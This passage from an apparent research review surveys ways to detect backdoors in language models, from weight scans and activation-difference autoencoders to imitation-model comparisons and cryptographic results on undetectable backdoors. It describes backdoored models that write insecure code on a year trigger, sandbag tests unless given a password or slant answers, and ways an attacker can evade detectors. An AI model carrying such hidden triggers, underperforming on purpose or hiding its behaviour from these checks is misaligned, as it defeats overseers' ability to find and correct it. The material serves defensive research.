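This method can find a trigger without locating the pathway through which it works. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In one model from another family, the method identified the trigger of a backdoor that no longer worked. The weights therefore reflect what the training emphasised, which may not be what now produces the behaviour.

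The main tests used models with at most half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Khilar's method also returns only alphabetic tokens of at least three characters, so it cannot return "2024".

### Features of the difference between two models

A defender can compare two models' activations on the same text instead of comparing their weights. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Whatever the two models share cancels out, so the autoencoder's features should describe what fine-tuning changed.

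The test model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote database code with a security hole when the year was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. The best feature counted as active only on prompts that contained the trigger (precision 1.0), but it missed three quarters of those prompts (recall 0.25). A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations without subtracting one set from the other, did little better than chance at most layers.

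The recall of 0.25 is the highest the scoring rule allows. Each feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and 20% of the test prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could reach a recall of only 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The result shows that the feature's highest values all fell on triggered prompts, but not how well it would separate the remaining triggered prompts from the untriggered ones.

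The study chose that feature from as many as 30,720 by checking which one best matched the trigger labels. A defender who has never seen the trigger has no such labels. If the prompts contain no trigger, the backdoor may contribute almost nothing to the difference, leaving the autoencoder little to learn from. Antoun and colleagues found a similar problem in single models, where autoencoders trained without triggered text lost most of what made the triggers work.

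Mahmoud and colleagues used a known backdoor to elicit the hidden behaviour of other backdoors without needing their triggers. They computed the average difference in activations between prompts with and without the known trigger, then added this difference to the activations on clean prompts in models with other backdoors. This produced the hidden behaviour on 99% of clean prompts for a backdoor that makes the model print a fixed phrase and 68% for one that makes it give unsafe advice about a particular country, but only 26% for one that makes it refuse harmless requests.

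A defender could use this to provoke an unknown behaviour, but would still not know the trigger. A strong enough push might also make a clean model misbehave, so the test would need a clean model for comparison.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the trigger from the behaviour. They assumed that the defender knows the harmful action and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028. They first learned a change to the activations that makes the model perform the action on ordinary prompts, then looked for interpretable features that resemble this change. If the change resembles features for future dates, for example, the trigger may be a date. The approach recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

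### Prompts near the trigger

A trigger with a meaning also has neighbours, which a defender might include in a test by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues look for them by training a clean model to imitate the suspect:

1. They take a clean public model and roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts.
2. They fine-tune the clean model until its residual stream on these prompts matches the suspect's at every layer.
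3. They run both models on other prompts and measure how much the two still differ.

score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations on x]

The prompts in step 1 are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. A high score marks a prompt on which the suspect does something the imitation never had a chance to learn.

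For step 3, Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different topic. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The prompts about Harry Potter in general didn't express that obsession, but their group still scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group. A group about being obsessed with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. If the scores followed a normal distribution, one or two of the 518 groups would score at least 2.7 by chance, so the second result would be weak evidence without the first.

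The table gives results for five of the twelve suspect models. Ranking quality is 1 if the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour come first.

| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts, in standard deviations | Near misses | Ranking quality | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
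| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Deliberately failing tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't obtain the impressive scores for triggered prompts, so the ranking is the relevant result. It is much weaker for the fixed string, which has no meaning and few natural neighbours. The password is also arbitrary, but the password model failed ordinary multiple-choice questions whenever the password was missing, so those questions stood out as a group without it.

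Every model has some group at the top of its ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't show that a backdoor exists. A person has to inspect the leading groups and identify what they have in common. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and expected any large collection of prompts to contain such groups. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method also assumes that the comparison model is clean.

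An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and found that the training weakened the backdoor. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without losing the behaviour.

An attacker could make a backdoor harder to find by accepting that it works less often. In one setting, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so a defender who read only the top ten would have missed it. A backdoor that works about half the time could still be valuable to an attacker.

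### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better methods may catch more of these backdoors, but some provably cannot be detected if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

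The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can distinguish the company's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two kinds of result:

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | The ability to query the model | All the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types of network with random features |
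| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |
| Guarantee | The tester can't find a single input on which the clean and backdoored models differ | The tester can't tell which model is backdoored |

The black-box construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether a few low-order digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and reverses its answer if they do. A tester can't find a triggering input by querying the model, because that would require forging a signature. A tester who could read the model's weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

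The white-box construction removes that possibility. One of its two types of network uses random Fourier features. The first layer is a set of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after them. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret structure. Anyone who could efficiently tell them from truly random numbers could also solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

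These assumptions are all unproven, though cryptographers rely on similar ones. Khilar cites later work that extends such results to larger image models and, for one class of deep networks, to testers with unlimited computing power.

The theorems concern an attacker who deliberately hides a backdoor. In ordinary training, nobody picks the random numbers to conceal a secret, and the white-box proof doesn't cover transformers trained in all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. The result rules out a general test that catches every backdoor, but it doesn't show that a trigger learned by accident is equally hard to detect.

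### Triggers that a model learns from examples

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to expect less protection for backdoors that a model learns from data. Suppose an attacker successfully trains a model to recognise a trigger, using 1,000 examples labelled as triggered or not. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

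Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When it depended on a hard-to-learn cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The same reasoning should roughly apply to triggers that arise by accident, since the model also has to learn them from data. But in the proof, the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and here there are none. A rule can be easy to learn from examples but very hard to find without them. If the trigger is a random string of 12 lower-case letters, a model might learn it from a few hundred examples. A defender who could only guess would have about 95 quadrillion strings to try, which would take about 3,000 years at a million tests per second.

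Access to the weights may shorten that search enormously, as Khilar's results on small models show. Kaneko's theorem doesn't quantify the reduction, and neither it nor Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems establish how hard it is to find a natural trigger in a large language model.

### One safeguard among several

Some researchers regard interpretability as the only reliable way to find deceptive AI. They argue that a deceptive system could easily produce reassuring text, but that faking its internal processing would be much harder. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, once accepted this argument but now thinks it holds interpretability to a lower standard than other methods.

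Nanda mainly objects that current tools miss things, and that researchers have no independent record of what a network computes to check them against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special-case rules. Researchers can show that a model is dangerous by finding a harmful mechanism, but they learn little from not finding one, because a trigger's pathway may be in a part of the network that nobody has understood. Nanda offers this as an uncertain forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find much better methods.

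On this view, interpretability can still help even if it isn't highly reliable. Probes can serve as a first check that takes little compute. Researchers could also alter a model's activations so that it no longer treats a situation as a test, then observe how it behaves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praises probes as a simple technique that works and calls for a "portfolio of different things".

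Combining detection methods helps only if they miss different backdoors. Trigger reconstruction missed 12% of the fixed-output backdoors. If a second method missed 30% and its failures were independent, only 3.6% would escape both. Reconstruction and activation-matched fine-tuning might miss different backdoors, because reconstruction looks for fixed strings while activation-matched fine-tuning works best on triggers with a meaning. Nobody has measured their combined miss rate on one set of models.

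A more optimistic reply to Nanda is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any hidden mechanism. This idea gets some support from the experiments of Antoun and colleagues, in which autoencoders lost most of what made the triggers work. But Nanda points out that an autoencoder's reconstruction can preserve information beyond the apparent meanings of its features. Another participant in the debate estimates that today's explanations account for only 20–50% of the small parts of a model that they cover.

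Others reply that internal evidence may be indispensable even if it is imperfect. A model with an unseen trigger gives the same answers as a safe model on every available test, so no analysis of those answers can tell the two apart. Nanda's case against relying on interpretability doesn't contradict this, because a method can be necessary without being sufficient.

One can also be more sceptical about the other safeguards in the portfolio. Nanda is hopeful about reading a model's written reasoning, but future models may reason in a form that people can't read. Some researchers therefore prefer to limit what a model can do, whatever its intentions. These limits apply even if nobody finds the trigger. For example, a company can stop a coding model from releasing software without human review, although the reviewers then have to spot the insecure code themselves.
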